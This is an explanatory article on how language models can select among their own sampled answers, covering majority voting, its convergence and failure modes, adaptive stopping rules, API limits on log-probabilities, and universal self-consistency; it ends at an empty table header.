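# Language models as their own evaluators: majority voting, self-certainty and sharpening

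## Choosing among a model's own answers without an outside judge

A large language model is a program that generates text to follow a given piece of text, called the prompt. Generation is partly random, so the same model can give two different responses to the same prompt, and on a hard question the two may well disagree. This variation is useful when there is enough computing power to generate many responses and keep the best. Picking the best is easy with an answer key or a program that can check the work. Often neither is available, and the only evidence comes from the model itself, such as how often an answer recurs among the samples or how the model grades its own output when prompted to do so.

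Procedures of this kind can improve the answer to a single question, but this takes more computation. They can also supply training data, so that a model learns from text that no person or outside system has approved. Researchers call both uses "self-improvement".

### A model as a distribution over responses

Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model generates response $y$ to prompt $x$. The base model is whichever model one starts from and samples, even if it has already been trained to follow instructions. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the theory on this subject, uses the term in this wide sense. Elsewhere in machine learning, it often means a model that has only learned to continue raw text.

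A model does not produce a response in one piece. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (the next-token distribution), the software draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a response of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_{\text{base}}(y_h \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})$$

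A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes tiny, so people add log-probabilities (called "logprobs" in the documentation of commercial models) instead of multiplying. Since no token's probability exceeds one, an extra token can never raise the product, so ranking responses by probability tends to favour short ones.

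Temperature is the usual control on how random the sampling is. The software raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one, and the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step.

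Greedy decoding does not always return the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the text can continue in three ways, with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33; after B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a response of probability 0.6 × 0.34, about 0.20, while the best response starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the most probable response when that response has more than half of the total probability, and they show that the guarantee fails without that majority. Long responses seldom come near one half, since even 300 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a combined probability of about 0.05.

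### The most likely response and the most likely answer

A response is the whole generated text, including any reasoning written out along the way. The answer is the final result that one extracts from it, for instance the number at the end. Many responses can share an answer, and the probability of an answer $a$ is the sum over all of them:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = a} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

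A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. A prompt poses an arithmetic problem whose correct answer is 18, and the model has only 42 possible responses.

| Answer | Responses that reach it | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (right) | eight, at 0.05 each | 0.40 |
| 20 (wrong) | one terse response at 0.15 and three at 0.05 each | 0.30 |
| Thirty other wrong answers | thirty, at 0.01 each, one per answer | 0.30 |

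The most likely response is the terse one, which is three times as probable as any other but gives the wrong answer, 20. The most likely answer, or modal answer, is 18, which is right. The two differ because the model spreads its probability for 18 over eight ways of working the problem, while half its probability for 20 belongs to the terse response. Anyone who asks for "the model's most likely output" therefore has to specify whether they mean the response or the answer, since only the most likely answer is right here.

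### Drawing many responses and keeping one

The general method, best-of-N, draws $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$ from the model, computes a score $r(x, y_i)$ for each, and returns the one with the highest score.

A selection rule can return a correct response only if at least one of the $N$ samples is correct. The share of prompts where this happens, called coverage or pass@N, is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy of any selection rule. If a single draw is correct with probability $p$ on some prompt, then at least one of $N$ independent draws is correct with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.1$, that is about 65% with ten draws and over 99% with fifty. The limit appears to be high in practice. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which standard models gave good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them, and they report the same from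 their own experiments.

Even when coverage is high, selecting a correct response is still hard. With $p = 0.1$ and fifty draws, about five responses are right and forty-five are wrong. The abstract of the AISTATS talk *Understanding Inference Time Compute* distinguishes three things that could tell them apart: a verifier with access to the ground truth, a separately learned model, and the language model itself. "External reward model" will refer to either of the first two, such as a test suite that runs the generated code or a network trained on human ratings. A self-reward is any score that one can compute from the base model alone.

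Self-rewards take several forms. Huang and colleagues list the probability of the response (sometimes adjusted for its length), other measures of the model's confidence, and the same model's verdict when prompted to act as a judge. Majority voting, the oldest and simplest procedure in common use, can also be treated as a self-reward, with each response scored by the number of samples that end in the same answer. When the model acts as a judge, a person has to write the grading prompt, but the prompt contains no information about which answer is correct.

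An external reward model does not guarantee good selection either. According to the same talk abstract, common ways of using more computation with a learned reward model do not improve steadily as the computation grows. But an external model's errors are at least partly independent of those of the model that wrote the answers. A self-reward comes from the same network that made the mistakes, so a misconception that makes a wrong response probable may also give it a high score.

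### What each method needs from the model

The choice of method is often settled before anyone asks which works best, because the methods need different kinds of access.

| Access | What the user gets back | A method that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | The text of each response | Majority voting over extracted answers |
| Probabilities of the sampled tokens | One number for each generated token | Scoring a response by its total log-probability |
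| Full next-token distributions | A number for every token in the vocabulary, at every step | Self-certainty, which measures how far those distributions are from uniform |
| A second prompt to the same model | A written judgement | Self-grading, or asking the model to pick the most consistent of its own responses |

Each of the first three rows requires more than the one before it. The last row requires no probabilities, only samples and a further request. Huang and colleagues build their theory on the second row. Their idealised user can only draw responses and read the probability of each. They measure a procedure by the total number of responses it draws, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of responses per prompt.

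Paying customers of the largest companies mostly cannot get log-probabilities. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires a request to leave out temperature and log-probabilities unless its reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works before replying, is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol and the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, do not offer "none", so customers cannot get log-probabilities from those two models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it.

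Even with reasoning switched off, a model's API may return only some of the probabilities a method needs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested earlier models with reasoning off and found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned the log-probability of each sampled token. Requests for the most likely alternatives to each token were less reliable. One user obtained five per token from GPT-5.1 but got server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when asking for two or more. Another user's request for twenty later succeeded on GPT-5.4 but failed on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These are customers' experiments, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. A model's vocabulary typically contains tens of thousands of tokens, so even with twenty alternatives, a score defined on the full distribution would have to be approximated from the most likely tokens.

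Anthropic gives developers less access. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns exactly one response per call. On Claude 4.7 and later models, setting the temperature below 1 produces an error. According to the October 7, 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, setting the temperature can also cause an error on the newly launched Claude Haiku 5.5.

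Google has also restricted access to token probabilities, after first expanding it. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Google's Vertex AI platform would show the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the feature was missing from Gemini 3 models, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, they were told that its absence was intended and covered all 3.X models. An error message quoted in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, supports this. Reports conflict on the older 2.5 generation. J_Kvt still received probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a user in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. Google's newer Interactions interface has also dropped the option of several candidate responses per request, according to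 a reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

None of this prevents a user from sampling fifty responses by sending the prompt fifty times, then asking the model to judge them in a further prompt, so nearly everyone can use the methods in the first and last rows of the table. The middle two are available mainly to people who run a model whose weights they can download, because they can read every next-token distribution.

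Hidden reasoning imposes a further limit. In the theory, a response includes its reasoning, but Anthropic's compatibility layer omits the model's thinking, and its native interface can return a summary. Customers can still extract final answers and count them, but they can't score the full response by its probability. In a second prompt, they can show the model only its conclusions or a summary of its reasoning.

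### The puzzle of where a gain could come from

Suppose someone draws fifty responses from a model, scores them with a self-reward and returns the highest-scoring one, and that responses chosen this way are right more often than single draws. Where does the improvement come from, if the system had no outside information about the right answer?

Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. Here the same model produces both the samples and the scores, and the selected response is a function of the two. Any information the selection provides about the right answer must therefore have been in the model already.

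However, the theorem limits information, which is different from accuracy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.7, a single draw is wrong three times in ten. A procedure that always returned the model's more probable answer would always be right. It would add no new information, because the model's distribution already favours the right answer, but it would keep information that a single draw partly loses. On a question the model answers correctly with probability 0.3, the same procedure would always be wrong, while a single draw would still be right three times in ten.

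A second possible source of gain is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two factors of 8,633 by hand takes much longer than confirming that 89 × 97 is correct, even though the number already determines its factors. Huang and colleagues similarly describe self-improvement as extracting "hidden knowledge" that a model contains but does not readily produce. In their account, the model is limited by computation, not by missing information. They make this precise for one self-reward, the probability the model assigns to a response. This is easy to compute for a given response by running the model over the text and multiplying the token probabilities. Finding the response with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. Best-of-N avoids this search by sampling candidates at random and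 using the model to score them.

This establishes a gap between scoring and finding, but not that the score is worth maximising. Huang and colleagues call any process that tilts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward "sharpening", and they acknowledge that one cannot know in advance whether any self-reward tracks performance on a task. They cite experiments in which self-improvement had worked as evidence that some do. The simplest self-reward, the probability the model assigns to a response, fails on the invented arithmetic problem, because a search that always found the most probable response would return the wrong answer, 20, every time.

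## Majority voting over answers that can be compared

Majority voting finds the answer a model gives most often, using samples alone. It works only when a program can compare the answers, as it can with numbers, multiple-choice letters or short strings. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as "self-consistency". *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses that term for the agreement of a model's answers across different contexts.

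### From samples to a count

The procedure has five steps.

1. Sample. Send the same prompt $N$ times at a temperature well above zero, since greedy decoding would produce the same response every time. Wang and colleagues drew 40 responses at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.
2. Extract. Find the final answer in each response. Wang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt so that responses would end with "The answer is", and on arithmetic problems their program took the first number after that phrase.
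3. Normalise. Rewrite the answers in a common form, so that "$18", "18.00" and "18" all count as 18.
4. Count the votes for each answer and return the answer with the most.
5. Break ties by a rule fixed in advance. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, also leave out any response without a readable answer, and they require a fallback in case no response has one.

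The winner needs more votes than any rival but not more than half, so "plurality voting" would be the more accurate name.

Careless normalising can change the result. In the invented arithmetic problem, the model gives the right answer, 18, with probability 0.40 and 20 with probability 0.30. If it wrote half of its 18s as "$18" and the program treated "$18" and "18" as different answers, each would have a probability of 0.20 and 20 would win the vote. Bay and Yearick (2026) had a related problem in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Their extractor read only numbers, but many answers in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, are algebraic expressions, so they did not report the vote's accuracy on it.

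Counting answers adds up the probabilities of all the responses that lead to the same answer, without the need to list them. Wang and colleagues call this marginalising over reasoning paths. Responses are sampled in proportion to their probability, so the eight routes to 18, at 0.05 each, get about 40% of the votes, while the terse response that leads to 20 gets 15%. Multiplying each vote by the probability of its response would count that probability twice. When they tried this with Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 59.9%, against 74.4% for the plain count. Gentler ways of weighting votes by confidence do less harm.

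### What the first experiments found

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones. They tested this on four models, with greedy decoding from the same prompt as the baseline. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning.

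| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

These numbers are now out of date. In the logs that Bay and Yearick reanalysed, a single response from Llama-3-70B is right 93% of the time on GSM8K, so majority voting can improve accuracy only a little.

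Some of the comparisons are still useful. Most of the gain from voting came from the first five or ten samples. Part of that gain only made up for the accuracy lost by sampling at random. On a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B was right 19.7% of the time with one random response, 23.6% with greedy decoding, and 24.9% with a vote over five samples. Varying the reasoning also helped more than varying the prompt. With LaMDA on GSM8K, a vote over 40 greedy responses, each to a different ordering of the worked examples, scored 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for 40 sampled responses to a single prompt. Voting did not help when the model never found the answer. UL2-20B scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

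On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so an answer that wins with 38 of 40 votes deserves more trust than one that wins with 12. This share can later help to decide which responses a model should train on.

### Where the vote converges

Suppose that one answer $a^*$ has a higher probability than any other, and that the draws are independent. Take any rival $b$. Score each draw +1 if its answer is $a^*$, −1 if it is $b$ and 0 otherwise. The total is then the lead of $a^*$ over $b$, and the expected score per draw is

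$$\Delta_b = P(a^* \mid x) - P(b \mid x) > 0$$

By the law of large numbers, the average score approaches $\Delta_b$ as $N$ grows, so the lead eventually becomes positive and stays positive. If the number of possible answers is finite, this holds against all the rivals at once, and the probability that the vote returns $a^*$ tends to one. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove the result in this way, and Bay and Yearick give a similar proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, adds a rate:

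$$P(b \text{ ties or beats } a^*) \le e^{-N \Delta_b^2 / 2}$$

If the gap is half as large, the same bound requires four times as many samples.

The proof never mentions the correct answer. With enough samples, the vote is almost always right on a prompt whose modal answer is correct and almost always wrong on any other. Its accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of prompts whose modal answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal-hit rate. Temperature, the wording of the prompt and the normalising program all affect this limit, because each of them changes the distribution of answers. The number of samples does not. (The vote converges in the same way on a moral question, where people may not agree that any answer is correct.)

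In the arithmetic problem, answer 18's lead over answer 20 grows by an average of 0.10 votes per draw, with a variance of 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.10², or 0.69. After 101 draws, the expected lead is 10.1 votes and its standard deviation is about 8.3, so by the normal approximation 18 wins about 89% of the time. After 401 draws, the expected lead is 40.1 votes, the standard deviation is about 16.6, and 18 wins about 99% of the time. The table also gives exact values for one and five draws, with ties broken at random.

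| Draws | Vote returns 18 | Vote returns 20 | At least one draw gives 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 57% | 36% | 83% |
| 101 | 89% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 401 | 99% | 1% | over 99.9% |

Now suppose that 20 were the right answer and the model's probabilities were the same. The third column would then be the accuracy of the vote, and the last column would be coverage. With 401 draws, the right answer would almost certainly be among them, but the vote would return it only about one time in a hundred, far less often than a single draw would.

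Accuracy rises from 30% to 36% before it declines. The first few votes mostly eliminate the thirty stray answers, which helps both leading answers. As more votes are added, the more common wrong answer increasingly beats 20, and accuracy falls. With only two possible answers, there are no stray answers to eliminate, so if the modal answer is wrong, accuracy falls with every additional pair of votes.

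When 18 is right, it wins with a probability below one half because the wrong responses are spread over several answers. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, isolates this effect with two prompts that each have three possible answers. A single response is right 40% of the time on both prompts. If the remaining 60% of responses all give the same wrong answer, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and accuracy tends to zero as votes are added. If they are split evenly between the two wrong answers, a vote of three is right 42.4% of the time, and accuracy tends to 100%.

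This is also why Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical result on majority decisions, can be misleading here. It assumes that each voter is right more than half the time, but majority voting can work well for a model that is right much less often if its errors are spread across many different answers.

The number of samples needed depends mainly on how close the two leading answers are. Bay and Yearick suggest sampling on the order of the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a P(a \mid x)^2$, and expect the vote to have settled by then. For the arithmetic problem this number is about four, yet a vote over five samples returns 18 only 57% of the time. Their rule of thumb works when one answer is well ahead, but it suggests far too few samples when the top two are close.

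### How far voting falls short of coverage

The gap between coverage and the vote's accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model produces a right answer but that answer loses the vote. Bay and Yearick measured this gap by reanalysing sampling logs that other researchers released. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the models are small or old by 2026 standards, but the logs contain far more samples per prompt than most experiments do.

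The first log has 10,000 responses to each of its GSM8K problems. Llama-3-8B was right 77% of the time with a single response, and voting raised this to 87%. Coverage reached 100%, so on about an eighth of the problems at least one response was correct but the vote chose a wrong answer. With Llama-3-70B, voting reached 97%.

The second log shows a much larger gap. It has 256 responses from Llama-3.2-1B to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A single response was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% at around 64 samples and then barely changed, while coverage rose to 88%. The log also supports the point about scattered errors. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's correct answers came on problems the model usually got wrong. According to the preprint's title, more sampling does harm, but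 the measured averages level off instead of falling. Gains on other prompts offset any losses on prompts where the most common answer was wrong.

The comparisons in work on newer models are less direct. Hariri and colleagues test open-weight reasoning models (models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer) and measure the quality of the pool of samples separately from the accuracy of the whole system. They note that more samples widen coverage, but the selection rule introduces its own failures. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) measures the most that any selection rule could gain over a single response. Across six models and four mathematics benchmarks, coverage with 32 samples was on average 14.4 points above single-response accuracy. The difference was largest for small models on hard problems and smallest for strong models that already solved almost every problem.

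*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) provides a rougher comparison from a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. Voting over eight attempts per problem by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that could run code, solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. The organisers estimated that with 20 attempts per problem, the same model would find at least one right answer for about 45.5 problems. Nitarach attributes the difference to right answers that lost the vote, but some of it must come from the twelve extra attempts, which will find some answers that the first eight missed.

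*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a gap between one attempt and the best of several also persists for frontier models on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal. In that work, the model selected among its attempts by verifying them itself rather than by voting.

Correlated errors are a common explanation for the limits of voting. Nitarach uses a formula from survey statistics in which $N$ votes with an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth only

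$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so that eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6. But repeated draws on a single prompt are independent under ordinary sampling. The same wrong answer keeps coming back because the model gives it a high probability, and it would do so even if no draw had any effect on another. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five separate sessions on the same problems, and they estimated the remaining correlation within a problem at about 0.0007. The correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 that they found across whole benchmarks arise because some problems are harder than others. Those correlations limit how precisely repeated sampling can measure a benchmark score, but they do not cap the vote.

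Nitarach also concludes that errors within a problem are uncorrelated, but the estimator used provides no evidence for this. With $N$ attempts, it always gives $-1/(N-1)$ unless all the attempts are right or all are wrong. The values of −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three therefore reflect only the number of attempts.

A different prompt could in principle raise the limit by changing which answer is most common. Nitarach tried this by giving the eight voters a mixture of four strategies, such as working through small cases first or working backwards from the goal. The three mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. Runs with a single prompt scored between 34 and 42, so the mixing had no detectable benefit.

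### Why a benchmark's curve can rise and then fall

Chen and colleagues found that adding votes could first raise and then lower accuracy on a whole benchmark. They ran GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. On high-school physics questions from the MMLU benchmark, accuracy rose with the first few calls and then fell. It also rose and then fell between 2 and 1,000 calls on AVeriTeC, where the model had to sort 500 claims into four categories.

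They explain this by saying that a benchmark mixes easy prompts, where the model's most likely answer is correct, with hard prompts, where it is not. On one easy AVeriTeC claim, the model chose the right category with probability 0.67. On a hard one, the right category had a probability of 0.34 and a wrong one had 0.56. More votes raise accuracy on the first claim and lower it on the second. In slides about the work, Chen puts 53% of the physics questions in the easy group and 47% in the hard group, so accuracy on those questions would approach about 53% as votes were added.

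The overall curve changes direction because the two groups settle at different speeds. Liu works this out exactly for questions with two possible answers. Let $q$ be the probability that a single response is right. Going from $2n+1$ votes to $2n+3$ changes accuracy on the prompt by

$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{\,n+1}\,(2q-1)$$

The last factor is positive when the right answer is the most likely one and negative otherwise. The middle factor shrinks as votes are added, most slowly when $q$ is near one half. The vote therefore settles early on prompts where $q$ is far from one half, and later changes come mostly from prompts where it is close. If the most likely answer is wrong on most of those close prompts, the curve turns down.

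In one of Liu's examples, the model is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the prompts and with probability 0.4 on the other 30%. A single response is right 75% of the time. Accuracy rises to 78.6% with three votes and 78.9% with five, slips to 78.5% with seven, and eventually falls to 70%. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of votes in a mixture of this kind, where a share $\alpha$ of the prompts is easy and a single response is right with probability $p_1$ on easy prompts and $p_2$ on hard ones:

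$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\left(\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

For Liu's example, the formula gives about 4.6, which rounds to the correct answer of five. The formula is sound where a rise is followed by a fall, but in the condition that Chen and colleagues print for that case, the inequality on the share of easy prompts is reversed, as their own simulations show.

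Single-response accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under majority voting with many votes. Liu constructs five populations of prompts that all have a single-response accuracy of 75% but end at about 67%, 70%, 75%, 79% and 100% with unlimited votes. Liu also proves that a test with $J$ labelled responses per prompt determines the accuracy of votes over up to $J$ responses but, without further assumptions, cannot determine the accuracy of larger votes.

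Some declines happen because the individual samples get worse, not because a wrong modal answer gets more votes. In Nitarach's competition runs, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 problems with eight votes but scored only 26 with 32 votes. The total running time was fixed, so each attempt had less time, and the accuracy of single attempts fell from 61% to 52%.

### Stopping early

A fixed number of votes wastes computation on prompts where the model almost always gives the same answer. Adaptive rules stop sampling once the votes so far make the winner seem clear.

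*EMS* (2026) stops collecting votes as soon as the remaining ones could no longer change the winner, so the result is the same as with the full vote. With 40 planned votes, this cannot happen before the 21st, because the last 20 votes could still match 20 identical answers. The saving is therefore always less than half, and it is small when the race is close.

Larger savings require some risk of stopping on the wrong answer. *BARS* (2026) describes several stopping rules, including ESC, which stops once a set number of consecutive answers are identical and returns the most common answer so far. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.95, the first five draws all give that answer 77% of the time. In the arithmetic problem, a run of five matching answers takes well over 100 draws on average, so a vote capped at 40 draws would usually use all 40.

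Adaptive-Consistency considers only the two leading answers, and *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out its calculation. Let the leader have $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, and let $\theta$ be the leader's true share of their combined probability. The rule starts with a uniform prior on $\theta$, so after the votes $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$. The leader is really ahead if $\theta > 1/2$, and sampling stops when the probability of this passes a chosen threshold.

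With a threshold of 95%, sampling continues after a count of 3 to 0, which gives 93.75%, and stops at 4 to 0, which gives 96.9%. A count of 6 to 1 is also enough to stop, but 40 to 30 gives only about 88%, so sampling continues. On a prompt where one answer has a probability of 0.95, the first four draws all give that answer 81% of the time, so the rule usually stops after four draws instead of 40.

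The threshold does not guarantee the same reliability on every prompt. In the arithmetic problem, the first four draws agree only about 3% of the time, but when they do, they agree on 20 in nearly a quarter of cases. The rule also checks the count after every vote, and each check is another chance to stop on a temporary lead. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) proves that a rule can stop only when the leader is at least two votes ahead, provided the rule does not stop after a single vote and never treats a given lead as stronger evidence when both answers have more votes.

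More cautious rules allow for the repeated checking, at a price. *BARS* gives the formula for one called the Martingale Majority Certificate, which subtracts a safety margin from the observed lead, measured as a share of the votes:

$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\sigma}_t^2\left(2\ln t + \ln\frac{\pi^2}{3\delta}\right)}{t}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of votes so far, $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$ is a variance estimated from them, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. With the variance of 0.69 from the arithmetic problem and an error probability of 5%, the margin takes about 2,800 draws to fall below the true lead of 0.10. A fixed vote of 401 draws returned 18 about 99% of the time. The certificate needs more draws because it has to hold at every possible stopping point, and the person running it does not know in advance how large the lead is.

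*Best-of-∞* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach from the two leaders to all the answers seen so far. It proves that its rule returns the modal answer with a probability as close to one as desired, if the sample cap and the evidence threshold are high enough. But the modal answer may be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, Adaptive-Consistency will usually return it after four draws, with the same apparent confidence as a right one.

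## Universal self-consistency: asking the model to pick from free-form answers

Majority voting needs a program that can tell when two answers are the same. Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue and draws five responses:

1. Air scatters blue light more than red.
2. Air molecules scatter short wavelengths the most, so blue light reaches the eye from every direction.
3. Sunlight bounces off the air, and blue bounces the most.
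4. The sky reflects the blue of the sea.
5. It mirrors the colour of the oceans.

Three of the five give the right explanation, scattering, and two give a common misconception. But a program that compares the texts character by character finds five different answers with one vote each. If it breaks the tie at random or returns the first response, the result is no better than a single sample, even if it has fifty to choose from. The same happens with summaries, essays and computer programs, because two long samples almost never match exactly.

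Universal self-consistency leaves the comparing to the model. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, describe the following procedure. (They are a different group from the Chen, Davis and colleagues who studied how accuracy changes with the number of votes.)

1. Draw $N$ responses. The experiments mostly used eight, at a temperature of 0.6 for Google's PaLM 2-L and 1.0 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.
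2. Put all of them into one prompt, numbered from 0, after the question and the words "I have generated the following responses".
3. End the prompt with the instruction "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus."
4. Read the number in the model's reply and return that response unchanged.

The reply is short, but the model has to read all $N$ responses again. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) found that with ten responses, the extra request added 7% to 18% to the running time and 8% to 20% to memory use across three open-weight models. The user also loses the measure of confidence that vote shares provide, because the reply doesn't show how many responses agreed.

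### Results with the models of 2023

Chen and colleagues compared the method with greedy decoding, with a random choice among the same eight samples and, where possible, with a vote. For code, they voted by running every program and choosing the most common output. The last column gives the score of a perfect selector, which always picks the best of the eight.

| Task and model | Greedy | Random choice | Vote | Universal self-consistency | Best of eight |
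|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries), gpt-3.5-turbo | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| ARCADE (Python notebooks), gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.0 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| GovReport (summaries of reports), PaLM 2-L | 38.8 | 38.5 | n/a | 40.2 | 46.1 |
| SummScreen (summaries of TV episodes), PaLM 2-L | 30.6 | 30.2 | n/a | 31.7 | 36.9 |
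| TruthfulQA (open questions), PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | n/a | 67.7 | 93.8 |

The mathematics and code rows give the percentage of correct answers. The two summary rows use ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's summary shares with a summary written by a person. TruthfulQA consists of questions likely to prompt popular falsehoods, and its row gives the percentage of answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 model classified as truthful.

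These models are obsolete, but the comparisons between selection rules are still informative. On mathematics, the method came within half a point of an ordinary vote. On code, it did as well as the vote, even though the model read the programs without running them.

The gains on free-form tasks are harder to interpret. On SummScreen, BERTScore, a second measure of similarity to the reference summary, fell slightly, from 58.7 with greedy decoding to 58.3 with universal self-consistency. On TruthfulQA, gpt-3.5-turbo gained 2.7 points over greedy decoding, about half of PaLM's gain. The 93.8 in the last column is probably too high, because the perfect selector used the same classifier that did the scoring. If all eight answers to a question were false but the classifier approved one, the question still counted as a success.

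Universal self-consistency and majority voting chose matching responses more often than either was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that a model can judge consistency more easily than correctness. But if seven of eight responses agree, a random choice will match the majority vote seven times in eight, so the match rate means little without a comparison to random choice.

### Models that fail to recognise agreement

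Oh and Lee made that comparison by drawing ten responses per question and measuring how often the selected response belonged to the most common group. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, universal self-consistency picked from that group 86.2% of the time and random choice 83.7%, so the small model hardly detected the majority.

A larger model did somewhat better. Across seven benchmarks, universal self-consistency raised the share from 74.9% to 79.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.2% to 90.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. Even the larger model did slightly worse than a random choice on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. (On the free-form benchmarks, GPT-4.1 decided which response was the most common, so those figures depend on its judgement.)

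Accuracy follows the same pattern. On six benchmarks with short answers, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.3% with a single response, 67.7% with universal self-consistency and 72.2% with a vote. The 70B model averaged 81.4%, 82.5% and 82.7%, respectively.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that universal self-consistency scored below greedy decoding with Llama-3.1-8B on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, but above it with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They suggest that the small model could not recognise consistency between programs. The Qwen model is four times as large and also specialises in code, so the comparison does not show whether size or specialisation made the difference. In the two replies they print from the small model, it compared the answers to a school word problem before choosing one, but immediately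 named Response 0 for a programming problem without comparing the programs.

Adding candidates can make the choice worse. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K was lower with 16 responses than with eight. Performance on SummScreen stopped improving after five responses, while performance on TruthfulQA and BIRD-SQL continued to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty reading long prompts and count poorly, and they recommend using about eight candidates. Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B show the decline over a wider range of candidate counts. CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict the output of a short Python program.

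| Benchmark | Method | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
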